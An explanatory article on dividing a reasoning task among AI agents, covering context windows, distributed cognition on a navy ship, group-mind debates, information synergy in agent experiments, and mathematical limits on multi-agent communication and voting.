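# Splitting a reasoning process across AI agents, shared memory, tool calls and context windows

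## What it means to split a reasoning process across agents

AI agents split a reasoning process when each works out part of one problem and none has all of the reasoning. Developers now build systems this way for tasks ranging from searching a company's documents to writing very long mathematical proofs.

A clinic wants to know whether a van-load of vaccine will still be usable on arrival. According to the delivery schedule, the van will arrive at 18:00 on Tuesday. The temperature log shows that the cargo rose above 8 °C at 15:00 on Monday and has stayed there. Under the manufacturer's instructions, staff must discard the vaccine after more than 24 hours above 8 °C. Three AI agents each read one of these documents and send a line of text to a fourth agent, which has read none of them. The fourth agent needs all three facts to answer the clinic. It calculates that the vaccine will have been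 above 8 °C for 27 hours on arrival, which is over the 24-hour limit, and tells the clinic to discard the load.

Each of these agents consists of a language model and some ordinary software around it. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by adding that token to the text and repeating the computation. The computation uses the model's weights and its context. The weights are a large set of numbers produced by training, and they carry general knowledge, such as what a refrigerated van is. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the context as the set of tokens the model has when it produces its output. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the model has no other source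 of information. A log from this Monday can't be in the weights of a model that finished training months ago, so an agent without the log in its context can only guess at the log's contents.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, compares it to working memory. Text gets into it in several ways. A user types some. The model can also make a tool call: it writes a request to an outside program, perhaps a search engine or a calculator, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop of this kind, with a context window of its own. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agents, write one turn of the loop as a product of two probabilities, which in simplified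 notation is

π(z, a | h) = π(z | h) × π(a | h, z)

Here h is the agent's history so far, z is the reasoning it writes next, and a is the action that follows, such as a tool call or a final answer. The weights determine the function π. Given the weights, the agent's reasoning depends on its history, and its action depends on both its history and that reasoning. Four agents have four histories, and in the formula one agent's h does not affect another's action.

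The fourth agent in the vaccine case is a manager, an agent that assigns parts of a task to others and combines what they return. Agents can pass information to each other in messages, which are text that one agent sends into another's context. They can also use shared memory, a record outside any one agent, such as a folder, database or code repository, that several agents read and write. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "context" broadly enough to include tools and memory stores. The narrower sense, what is in an agent's context window, is more useful here because a temperature log in a shared folder doesn't affect an agent's subtraction until a tool call brings the relevant line into that window.

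### Four things to divide

The vaccine case divides the input, so each agent reads a different part. This suits large piles of documents, but it works badly when a fact looks unimportant on its own, because the agent that reads it may have no reason to pass it on. For example, an agent reading a schedule may not report an arrival time unless the manager has asked for it.

The clinic's software could have divided the steps instead. One agent would find the time in the log, another would count the hours to delivery, and a third would compare the total with the limit. All three might have access to the same documents, or each might see only the previous agent's result. In the second case, the last agent would have nothing to check the count against, so it would use a wrong count in its comparison.

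Now suppose the vaccine is ruined and the clinic needs a replacement by Wednesday. Three agents each try a different supplier, which divides the search. The clinic needs only one attempt to succeed and can discard the others, but it must have a reliable way to recognise a success. That is easy when a supplier confirms an order and much harder when the agents return three competing diagnoses.

Time is the last of the four. An agent that has worked on a job for days may run out of room in its context window. It then writes notes, and a successor starts with those notes in its context. Even if the successor runs on the same model, it has nothing of the earlier work except what the notes preserve. Anthropic likens this to *Memento*, a film about a man who cannot form new memories and relies on written notes. A milder version happens in ordinary conversations. When the user sends a new message,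 Anthropic's software removes Claude's reasoning from earlier turns and keeps the answers. During a chain of tool calls, it keeps the reasoning too, since losing it can break the train of thought.

Large projects usually combine these methods. A team might search for an approach in parallel, divide the chosen approach into steps, and have each agent leave notes when its context window fills.

### Partition, reassembly and checking

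Such systems differ in how the designers or the agents themselves divide the task, its information or its steps, in how the partial results are combined into one answer, and in who or what checks that answer.

Combining the agents' results gets less attention than it deserves. If the agent with the temperature log had reported only that the cargo warmed up "on Monday", its message would have been true but useless, because the vaccine could have been warm for anywhere from 18 to 42 hours. Systems are often designed to compress information this way. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes systems in which specialised agents do focused tasks and the main agent receives only condensed summaries. Each agent that writes a summary decides what the main agent can reason about, usually without knowing what the other summaries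 contain.

A verifier is a procedure for checking whether a result, or one part of it, is correct or better than another. Recounting the hours is a verifier for the manager's arithmetic, but not for the claim that the vaccine is unusable.

Suppose the answer is right and the clinic asks why. The agent with the log can confirm 15:00 on Monday but has never seen the manufacturer's limit. The manager can state all three facts, but it has read none of the documents and relies on the other agents' reports. The full justification is spread across the group, with no single agent holding all of it. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described human teams in similar terms and called this distributed cognition. In a case this small, it seems fair to say that the manager knows the answer, since people know most things by relying on others and the manager could always open the three documents. That claim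 is weaker when the documents would overflow any context window, or when the argument has thousands of steps and no agent has seen more than a few.

It also makes checking hard. Suppose the temperature logger's clock runs four hours behind local time, so 15:00 in its log is 19:00 at the clinic. The vaccine will have been warm for 23 hours on arrival, and it is fit to use. All three agents copied their documents correctly and the manager subtracted correctly, so checking each of the four separately would not reveal that the answer is wrong. The error comes from an unstated assumption that the schedule and the log share a clock, which an agent could notice only with details of both in the same context.

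A checker could reread everything, but it would then need the large context that the split was supposed to avoid. Agents could instead include more information in each message, such as the time zone in this example. This approach goes furthest in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. One agent's theorem can be used in another's proof only if the two formal statements fit, but no comparable system exists for vaccine deliveries.

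### Why split at all

A single agent would have done better with the vaccine question. The three short documents fit easily in one context window, and an agent that saw them together might have spotted the problem with the clocks. The reasons for splitting apply to bigger jobs.

Some jobs do not fit in one context window. Current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by Anthropic's estimate. Agents fill the window faster than ordinary chats do, because every tool request and result counts toward the limit. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, at the risk of losing details. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents in environments of adjustable size, the software cut off earlier material once descriptions of the environment outgrew the window, and the agents had to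 repeat tool calls to get it back.

A model's work gets worse well before its context window is full. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, a company that sells databases for AI applications, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Newer models have the same problem. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and measured separately how well they find a fact in a long text and how well they keep track of something that changes. One task is a game of cups and balls on a hundred tables at once, each with five cups and three balls. The text lists one swap after another, and the model must then say where the balls are on a single table. A patient person with a pencil would get this right, but a model can get it wrong by missing one swap.

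Each score below is an average over six tracking tasks, several of them about computer code or financial markets. The unit is standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and input lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

| | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
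| Naive guessing | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

At 512,000 tokens, the leading models still found facts almost perfectly, but on the cup game and two similar tasks they often did no better than naive guesses. A short program would solve the cup game exactly, but Yen and colleagues had told the models not to rely on code, because many real tasks are too loosely structured to hand to a program. The scores therefore describe what a model can do within its own context. Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher.

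The same pattern appears in more everyday work, such as answering questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at context lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, and much of the loss came from invented answers about things not in the documents.

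Splitting a long text into shorter pieces would not remove all the difficulty, because some of it comes from the task rather than the length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) kept its synthetic texts at about 128,000 tokens and varied the task, which was to find a short run of neighbouring words that met some condition, such as alphabetical order. Accuracy fell steeply as the task was made harder, for instance by planting runs with a single pair out of order. Most models also did much worse when asked for every matching run instead of any one, even though the correct answer stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better.

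Where length is the problem, some tasks divide neatly. A manager can cut the list of swaps into sixteen stretches and give each to a different agent. Each agent reports where the contents of each cup on the chosen table end up after its stretch, which it can work out without knowing where the balls are. The manager then chains the sixteen reports in order. This lets each agent work at a length where models do well, but the combined result can only be relied on if all sixteen reports are right. If each report has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all sixteen will be right about 44 per cent of the time.

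More generally, splitting a text across agents removes many of the direct relationships between its tokens. In the standard design of language models, as The Decoder notes, every token relates to every other, so the number of relationships grows with the square of the text's length. Sixteen agents that each hold a sixteenth of the text together cover only a sixteenth of those relationships. The rest connect tokens in different agents' windows, so the agents have to convey any that matter through messages or shared files. This matters little in the cup game, where a few positions summarize a whole series of swaps. A contract dispute can't be summarized this way, because any clause may change the meaning of any other.

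The remaining reason to split the work is to finish sooner. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that this model, released in November 2026, takes 44 minutes per task on the firm's index at its maximum setting. It writes about 103 tokens a second. At that speed, one agent needs about 2.7 hours to write a million tokens, while ten agents working at once need about 16 minutes, provided the steps don't all have to happen in order. The million tokens cost $40 either way, but a document that several agents need is billed each time one of them reads it.

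## A ship's navigation team and the claim that groups think

Ships' crews split up their reasoning long before software systems did. Edwin Hutchins, the anthropologist who described such teamwork as distributed cognition, was a navigator himself. He recalls in *Navigating US Navy Ships* that he went to sea on several ships to watch the work on the bridge. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) follows the crew of the USS *Palau*, a helicopter carrier, through San Diego harbour.

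Near land, a team of up to ten people works out the *Palau*'s position about every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the steps. A sailor announces over the intercom that it is time for a reading. Two pelorus operators, one on each side of the ship, look at landmarks through an alidade, a sight that shows the compass bearing alongside the view. Between them they report three bearings over the intercom. On the bridge, a recorder writes each number in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets it on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark at that angle. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water.

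The ship must be somewhere on each line, so two lines fix its position and the third checks it. Suppose the chart measures miles east and north of some point in the harbour. A tower at (2, 4) bears due north, so the ship is 2 miles east. A pier at (5, 1) bears due east, so the ship is 1 mile north, at (2, 1). From there, a lighthouse at (4, 3) should bear 045°. If the operator misreads the scale and reports 055°, the third line will miss the crossing by about half a mile, and the plotter will see the lines form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting at a point. The plotter can't tell from the triangle which reading is wrong, but the depth of the water may help, since the chart also shows the depth at each possible position.

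The pelorus operators can take bearings without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter can plot them without seeing the landmarks. Even the navigator, who supervises the team and understands the whole procedure, works mostly from the chart and the log. Hutchins argues that the tools work by changing the task rather than by making anyone cleverer. Calculating a position from three angles takes trigonometry, but the plotter only has to draw lines with a ruler and see where they cross.

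The crew also check one another. Sailors start with the simplest jobs and work their way up, so the senior ones know what the junior ones should be doing. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter by Hutchins, says this overlap in knowledge keeps the team going when one member fails. A report that Hutchins co-wrote says that to catch an error, someone must have access to it or to some sign of it, know what to expect, and be paying attention. When the recorder repeats a bearing aloud, everyone in earshot has access to it. The agents in the vaccine case had no access to the mismatch between the clocks.

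One person can fix a ship's position, but *Piloting*, a guide to navigation procedures, notes that civilian navigators have fewer people and must leave out steps. The Navy's larger team can take more readings at once and has more chances to catch a mistake. It can also reorganise itself. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important navigational instrument while entering a harbour. After some chaotic experimenting, the team settled into a new division of labour. Nobody had planned all of it, and parts came from individuals adapting to what their own jobs seemed to require.

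In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes a similar process in an airliner, as the pilots of an MD-80 prepare to land. The slowest safe speed depends on the aircraft's weight and the shape of its wings, which the pilots change by extending flaps and slats. About half an hour before landing, one pilot finds the printed card for the current weight, and both pilots slide markers around their airspeed dials to match the speeds on it. Later, when they are busy, they only have to see how close the needle is to a marker. Hutchins concludes that the markers are part of how the cockpit as a whole remembers and don't improve the pilots' own memory.

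### Does the group itself think?

Saying that the *Palau*'s crew itself thinks is a stronger claim than saying that its members work out a position together. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, accepted the stronger claim. For him, thinking is a property of the team, and it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute".

Some defenders of this view use an argument from *The Extended Mind* (1998), a paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that is mainly about individuals. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and sets off. Another visitor would recall the address, and we would normally say that she knew it before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto uses his notebook as she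 uses her memory, so what is written in it is part of his memory. Their parity principle is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in someone's head, we should also count it when it happens outside the head.

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) extend this approach to groups in *Recognizing group cognition*. They argue that a person who took, remembered and combined three bearings would be thinking, so by parity a crew that does the same is thinking too.

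Psychologists have looked for this kind of group ability in memory. Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for an arrangement in which members of a group remember different things and also remember who knows what. Huebner's *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* describes an experiment in which Wegner and colleagues asked pairs of people, some romantic couples and some strangers, to memorise a list of items from several categories. Half the pairs of each kind were told which person should concentrate on which categories. Without instructions, couples remembered an average of 31.4 items and strangers 27.6. With instructions, couples averaged 23.8 and strangers 30.1. Wegner proposed that the instructions disrupted an unspoken division of labour that the couples already had.

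The experiment is good evidence that couples divide up what they remember. It is weaker evidence that a couple has a memory of its own, because two ordinary memories, plus each partner's beliefs about the other, could produce the same scores. Huebner defends group memory only when people work closely together to reconstruct a shared past, and he doubts that looking things up on the internet extends anyone's mind.

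Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that inferences from group problem solving to a group mind are either invalid or assume what they are supposed to prove. The sentence "The movers carried the piano upstairs" is true if each mover contributed to a single event, the carrying of the piano. Nobody takes it to mean that there was also a group agent. On Ludwig's account, "The crew found the ship's position" can be true in the same way, since it requires only that several agents contributed to one outcome. As with the piano, it doesn't matter whether any of them could have done it alone.

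The best reply is that we explain a crew's abilities in much the same way as a person's. Sailors come and go, but the crew's way of fixing a position, and the kinds of error it tends to catch, can stay much the same. To explain that, we have to describe how the crew is organised: who talks to whom, what they log and where they plot the bearings. We explain a person's abilities by how the parts of the brain work together, even though no single neuron could work out the ship's position. It therefore seems arbitrary to call the result thinking in a person but not in a crew.

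Ludwig could accept everything in that explanation except the last step. Neurons have no beliefs or aims, so the beliefs and aims must belong to the person. But sailors do have beliefs and aims, and once we know what each sailor believes, wants and says to the others, it is unclear what a belief held by the crew would add. *Group-Level Cognition* distinguishes the claim that groups have a psychology from an intermediate claim, that individuals have some psychological traits that show up only in groups. On the intermediate view, the plotter may need a team to find the ship's position but is still the one who thinks.

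The sides disagree about what something needs to count as a thinker. Watching the bridge for longer wouldn't settle this, because they all expect the same talk and the same lines on the chart. Whichever side is right, people can split a line of reasoning, as the *Palau*'s crew did every three minutes.

### From sailors to AI agents

According to Latour, Hutchins thought a computer was a poor model of a person's mind but perhaps a good model of a whole team with its tools and procedures. Much of what he saw on the bridge carries over to teams of AI agents. A shared file, like a chart, can hold information that no agent has in its context. A suitable tool can replace a hard task with an easy one, as a short program would in the game of cups and balls. An agent can repeat a number back to its sender to catch transmission errors.

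Unlike sailors, AI agents are often copies of the same model. They have from the start the overlapping knowledge that sailors build up over years of changing jobs, so any copy can take over another's job if it gets the right context. But copies also tend to share weaknesses. If a model often misreads a certain kind of table, a second copy checking the first may well misread it too.

Researchers can also establish much more easily what information an AI agent had. The plotter might overhear a remark or glance out of a window, and nobody could later list everything he had noticed. An agent's context is a definite sequence of tokens, so researchers can give a fact to one agent and withhold it from the others, or rerun an agent with a single message changed. They can't withhold what is in the weights, which every copy shares, so a clean test needs facts that the model couldn't have learned in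 training.

The University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes that the ship's crew keep no explicit record of who did which task, and that each new gauge reading replaces the last. Software can save every message and tool call that passes between AI agents, but that log still leaves out the computation inside the model that produced each message.

### Information that no member has alone

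When agents have separate contexts, we can ask precisely how much the group knows together that no member knows alone. Information theorists call this synergy. Suppose agents A and B each hold one bit, a 0 or a 1 from its own coin toss. The target is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| A's bit | B's bit | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A's bit is 0, the target could still be either number, with equal chances. The same is true if A's bit is 1, so A has learned nothing about the target, and neither has B. Together they know it exactly. Mutual information, written I(X; T), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about T, on average. Here

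I(A; T) = 0, I(B; T) = 0, I(A, B; T) = 1 bit

Most cases are more mixed, and a method called partial information decomposition divides the total into four parts:

I(A, B; T) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is information that either agent could supply alone. If A and B held copies of one bit and the target was that bit, all the information would be redundant. In the coin example, all the information is synergy. Bearings fall somewhere in between, since a single bearing narrows the ship's position to a line. None of this requires thinking, because two coins in sealed envelopes would have the same synergy.

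Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in the behaviour of AI agents playing a guessing game. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many players there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

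Agents that all think alike get stuck. If ten agents have a target of 83 and all guess 8, their guesses add up to 80, which is too low. If they all then guess 9, the total is 90, which is too high. Three need to guess 9 while seven guess 8, and they have to reach that split without talking.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained the game and recommended halving the range of possible guesses each time. The second also gave each agent a persona, an invented character with a background and personality. The third added advice to think about what the others might guess. One agent given this advice reasoned that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

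For each pair of agents, Riedl measured how much their current guesses revealed jointly, but not separately, about the pair's next guesses. He then compared the result with shuffled versions of the data. About 32 per cent of groups showed significant synergy, when chance alone would give about 5 per cent. Another test used the group's error V, the amount by which the total missed the target:

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; V next)

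A positive S means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do. Only 3.5 per cent of groups passed this test individually, no more than expected by chance, but a test pooling all the groups was highly significant.

The advice to think about others changed how the agents coordinated. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups that received this advice. However, they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, and Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the shared feedback.

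The link to performance is weaker. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the combination did (p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a team needs both a common aim and different roles. Evidence that the advice helped by increasing synergy fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053). Some findings depended on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges instead of two, the groups with the advice failed one version of the pairwise synergy test (p = 0.991) but were the only ones to pass a stricter version (p = 0.025).

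Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each set of instructions. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14 per cent of games, while the other three won 51 to 75 per cent and showed stronger signs of synergy. With three of the four models, personas alone led to more wins than personas plus the advice. Agents running Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, and Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

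*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of measurement for testing whether a team is more than the sum of its parts, and uses Riedl's results as its example. Riedl warns that synergy is not evidence of sophisticated cognition, so Ludwig's objection still applies. Riedl also did not try to show that a team does better than a single agent. In this game, a single agent allowed to guess the total directly, from 0 to 500, would need at most nine guesses if it halved the range each time.

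## What mathematics says about dividing a problem among agents

Teams of agents help much more with some tasks than with others, and for simple tasks researchers can prove how much they help. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) analyses three such tasks: looking up one fact, keeping track of something that changes, and following a chain of linked facts. For each, it gives the number of steps and messages a team needs and examines whether any team could do better.

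In this model, w agents divide an input of N symbols into equal parts that don't overlap, and each agent sees only its own part. All the agents run the same language model. At each step, an agent writes one token of reasoning or sends one token to another agent or to all of them. It can receive only one token at a time. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer.

We can draw the team's work as a graph, with a dot for each step an agent takes. Arrows run from each step to the steps that directly depend on it, which may belong to the same agent or to one that received a message. The graph's size is the number of dots, which measures total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path along the arrows, which measures elapsed time. The other two measures are the number of agents and the communication budget, which is the number of steps at which an agent sends a message. Reading adds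 nothing to these measures because a language model takes in its whole input at once, so the graph covers only the steps that follow.

### Three tasks

Suppose a table is split among three agents, and all three are asked for the entry for 7. The first agent has 4:C and 8:A, the second has 6:E and 1:H, and the third has 7:D and 2:X. The third agent finds the 7 and sends D to the manager. A language model can find an entry in its context in one step, because its attention mechanism compares the question with every token at once. Depth therefore stays constant however long the table gets, although total work grows with the number of agents, since they all have to search. Communication also stays constant, but only if the agents that find nothing send no messages. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried this with real models, those agents replied "NOT_FOUND", so the number of messages grew with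 the number of agents.

The second task is to track a state. The simplest example is parity, which is 0 if a string of bits contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number. Four agents can divide the string 11100100 into 11, 10, 01 and 00, and they find parities of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first agent sends its 0 to the second, which combines it with its own 1 and gets 1. At the same time, the third sends its 1 to the fourth, which also gets 1. The second agent then sends its result to the fourth, which combines the two 1s and gets 0, the correct answer for a string with four 1s. The team sent three messages and took about four steps in sequence (two to go through the bits and two to combine results), where a single agent would take eight.

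In general this protocol has a depth of about N/w + log₂ w. The first term is the time each agent spends on its own part, and the second is the number of rounds of combining, since each round halves the number of results. Leaving out constant factors, a million bits would take:

| Agents | Steps in sequence | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 10,007 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 999 |
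| 10,000 | 114 | 9,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 999,999 |

Combining the results in pairs is much faster than sending them all to one manager. With 1,000 agents, a single manager would have to take in their messages one at a time, and the job would take about 2,000 steps. With 10,000 agents, it would take over 10,000 steps, because the manager would become the bottleneck. For the same reason, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that systems for summarising long documents, many of which have a single manager, should combine results in stages.

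The protocol works for any task with a finite set of operations in which doing two in a row is always equivalent to doing one operation from the set. The game of cups and balls qualifies because two rearrangements of five cups are equivalent to a single rearrangement. But with cups, unlike parity, the amount of communication depends on how the list is divided among the agents. The sixteen agents with consecutive stretches needed only one short report each. If one agent takes the odd-numbered rearrangements and another the even-numbered ones, neither can combine any two of its own without knowing what came between them, so the information they must exchange grows in proportion to the length of the list.

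The third task is to follow links. Someone asks a team, "Who is the friend of b's boss?" One agent has only the fact that b's boss is a, and another has only the fact that a's friend is c. The manager asks everyone who b's boss is, and the first agent replies "a". The manager then asks who a's friend is, and the second agent replies "c". The second agent couldn't tell that its fact was relevant until the first agent had replied.

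Following a chain of k links takes about k rounds, each with a question and a reply. Adding agents doesn't reduce the number of rounds, and it increases the total work because every agent checks its facts in every round. A single agent with all the facts would be about as quick. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which uses a different mathematical model, shows that one language model can follow such a chain with one reasoning step per link.

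The agents could try to save rounds by sending facts before anyone asks for them. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) calculates how many more reads this takes for a machine that reads tables in batches. Suppose there are ten tables of 1,000 entries, and each entry gives the place to look in the next table. With ten rounds, the machine needs ten reads. With nine, it needs 1,009, because it has to read a whole table without knowing which entry will matter. Saving each further round takes another 999 reads.

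Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, neither the number of messages a team sends nor its depth can be much less than k. For the bound on depth, they consider two agents that together hold all the relevant facts. As with the cups, the agents must exchange an amount of information proportional to k, but each can send only one token per step.

Spreading facts more thinly across a team can sometimes make it quicker. Suppose 1,025 agents form a chain and each knows only the address of the next. In the first round, every agent asks the next one for the address it holds, and learns the address two places ahead. In the second round, it asks the agent at that address, and learns the address four places ahead. The distance doubles each round, so after ten rounds the first agent has the address of the last, 1,024 places away. Computer scientists call this pointer jumping. It takes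 thousands of messages, and it works only because each agent knows whom to ask.

### Why a team can't save work

A single agent can simulate a team by writing the agents' tokens in turn, with a label before each token to show which agent it belongs to. On each turn, it attends only to the tokens that agent would have seen. The labels roughly double the length of the transcript, but the total work is otherwise the same. A team therefore can't solve a task with far less total work than a single agent needs. Under the model's assumptions, one agent needs about N steps to find the parity of N bits, so every team needs about N steps in total.

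Depth can fall because w agents can take w steps at once, but it can't fall below the size divided by w. Reducing depth also requires agents to send messages. Two agents can halve the time for parity with a single message. Cutting the time further by adding agents takes more messages, because any agent's part could change the answer, so every agent has to report.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove more generally that if a fixed number of messages is enough for teams of every size, a single agent can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps. When the input is divided so finely that each agent holds one symbol, each agent has almost nothing to work out alone, and a fixed number of messages adds only a few steps. A single model can do all the agents' separate work in parallel as it reads the input and then go through those few steps itself, so there is no long calculation for a team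 to shorten.

In practice, a team may still need less computation than a single agent imitating it, because size counts tokens, not the computation each one requires. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) note in *Let Me Think!* that several short contexts can take less computation than one long one, since computation grows with the square of the context length. The imitating agent also needs a context window big enough for everything the team read and wrote.

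Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, study what happens to a single agent with a small context window and an outside memory. For one family of calculations with n inputs, they show that the number of times the agent must call the model grows as

n²/(C + S) + n

where C is how much fits in the context and S is how much fits in the memory. With 10,000 inputs and room for 100 items in total, that is about a million calls. With room for 10,000 items it is about 20,000. The difference comes from recalculating results that the agent had no room to keep.

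How the agent accesses its memory also matters. If it can jump to any entry in a table of a million, it needs 100 reads to follow 100 links. If it has to scroll from one entry to the next, and reads only the entries that the links lead to, it scrolls past more than a million entries on average. Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of maths problems. Solving a whole chain in one call used much less input than going step by step but was less reliable.

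### Why voting can't replace messages

A simpler way to use many agents is to give each of them the whole input and take the most common answer. This works very badly for computing the parity of N bits. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give each voter a number of steps proportional to log N. A team of N agents can compute parity in that depth if each agent takes one bit and the team combines results in pairs. A vote that is always right needs a number of agents that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of Nᶜ, where c is a positive constant that depends on the model's design. However small c is, this eventually outgrows every fixed power of N.

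Parity is hard to compute by majority vote because it depends on every bit. Someone who has seen all but one bit of a random string knows no more about its parity than someone who has seen none. The proof represents each voter as a shallow network of AND and OR gates, and the vote as a majority gate that combines their outputs. A 1991 theorem shows that such a network must be enormous to compute parity. The result covers only votes that are never wrong, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for votes that are usually right.

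Mirtaheri and colleagues compared voting with one long chain of reasoning on a puzzle about maps. A map has two separate roads, with the place names shuffled, and the agent must say which of two towns lies at the other end of the road from its starting point. They assume that an agent reasons by looking up one place at a time and finding its neighbours. If each road has 100 links, an agent that looks up 99 places can always find the answer, while one that looks up 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time. When they gave reasoning models puzzles of this kind, voting was ineffective if each model's chain of reasoning was too short.

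They also proved a limit on voting among agents that each write only a fixed number of tokens. Unlike the parity result, that proof relies on an unproven conjecture about which problems are hard to compute. Neither result counts against voting when most agents answer correctly on their own, as they do on the single steps of the million-step puzzle described later.

### Do real agents fit the model?

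Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested their protocols mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model that is far behind current ones. In the parity test, which used strings of 16 to 512 bits, combining results in stages was more accurate than a vote of eight agents or a team with a single manager, especially on long strings. On chains of 4 to 20 links, asking for one link at a time generally beat voting, and the gap widened with longer chains. With only four links, voting sometimes won, perhaps because each extra round was another chance to fail.

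For the lookup test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and hid a sentence in up to 100,000 words of essays. They made ten attempts at each of 121 combinations of text length and sentence position. They report that the vote of eight agents was wrong at least once for 14 combinations, and every time for five of those. A team that divided the text was wrong at least once for only two combinations, and it found the sentence in most attempts at those.

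The tests show that these models could carry out the protocols when software routed messages between them. We can learn little from the tests about how much newer models would gain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues left out reasoning models, partly because such models tend not to follow a prescribed method.

Even a good protocol is fragile if agents make mistakes. In parity, one flipped bit makes the answer wrong and a second makes it right again, so the final answer is wrong whenever the number of mistakes is odd. If M calls to a model each have an independent chance ε of flipping the result, then

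P(wrong) = (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ) / 2

Combining 256 bits four at a time takes 85 calls. If each call has a 1 per cent chance of error, the final answer will be wrong 41 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing. The team of 1,000 agents with a million bits would need 1,000 results and 999 combinations. To be right nine times out of ten, it could make no more than about one mistake in every 18,000 of these steps. A single agent that went through the million bits in sequence would have to be even more accurate at each step.

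The proofs also assume hard attention, in which each part of the attention mechanism picks out only the token with the highest score. Real models take a weighted average over many tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that hard attention can do everything that a model storing its numbers with a fixed precision can do, so the lower bounds apply to such a model too. But a model that averaged with unlimited precision could read off the share of 1s in a string directly, without taking N steps. An agent that can run code, as in the cup game, would not need N steps either, so the bounds cover only what language models can do by writing tokens.

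The model assumes that the agents' parts don't overlap, so it doesn't cover debates in which everyone reads the same material, or teams in which every agent sees all the others' reasoning. In the lookup task, it also assumes that every agent knows the question. Chu and Shen (2026) drop that assumption in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. If an agent has a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and doesn't know which one its partner needs, it has to send about 64 bits to make sure the partner gets the right answer. If the partner asks first, seven bits are enough: six to name the entry and one to answer. In a test that limited messages to 64 tokens, pairs that asked first got 100 out of 100 lookups right, while pairs that sent as much of the table as would fit got 74.

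The advantage disappeared when software encoded the table compactly enough to fit all 64 entries in one message. But a reader still has to decode such a message. With a 1,024-entry table, the model Qwen3.5-27B received all the information it needed but still got three of 25 lookups wrong, until Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason.

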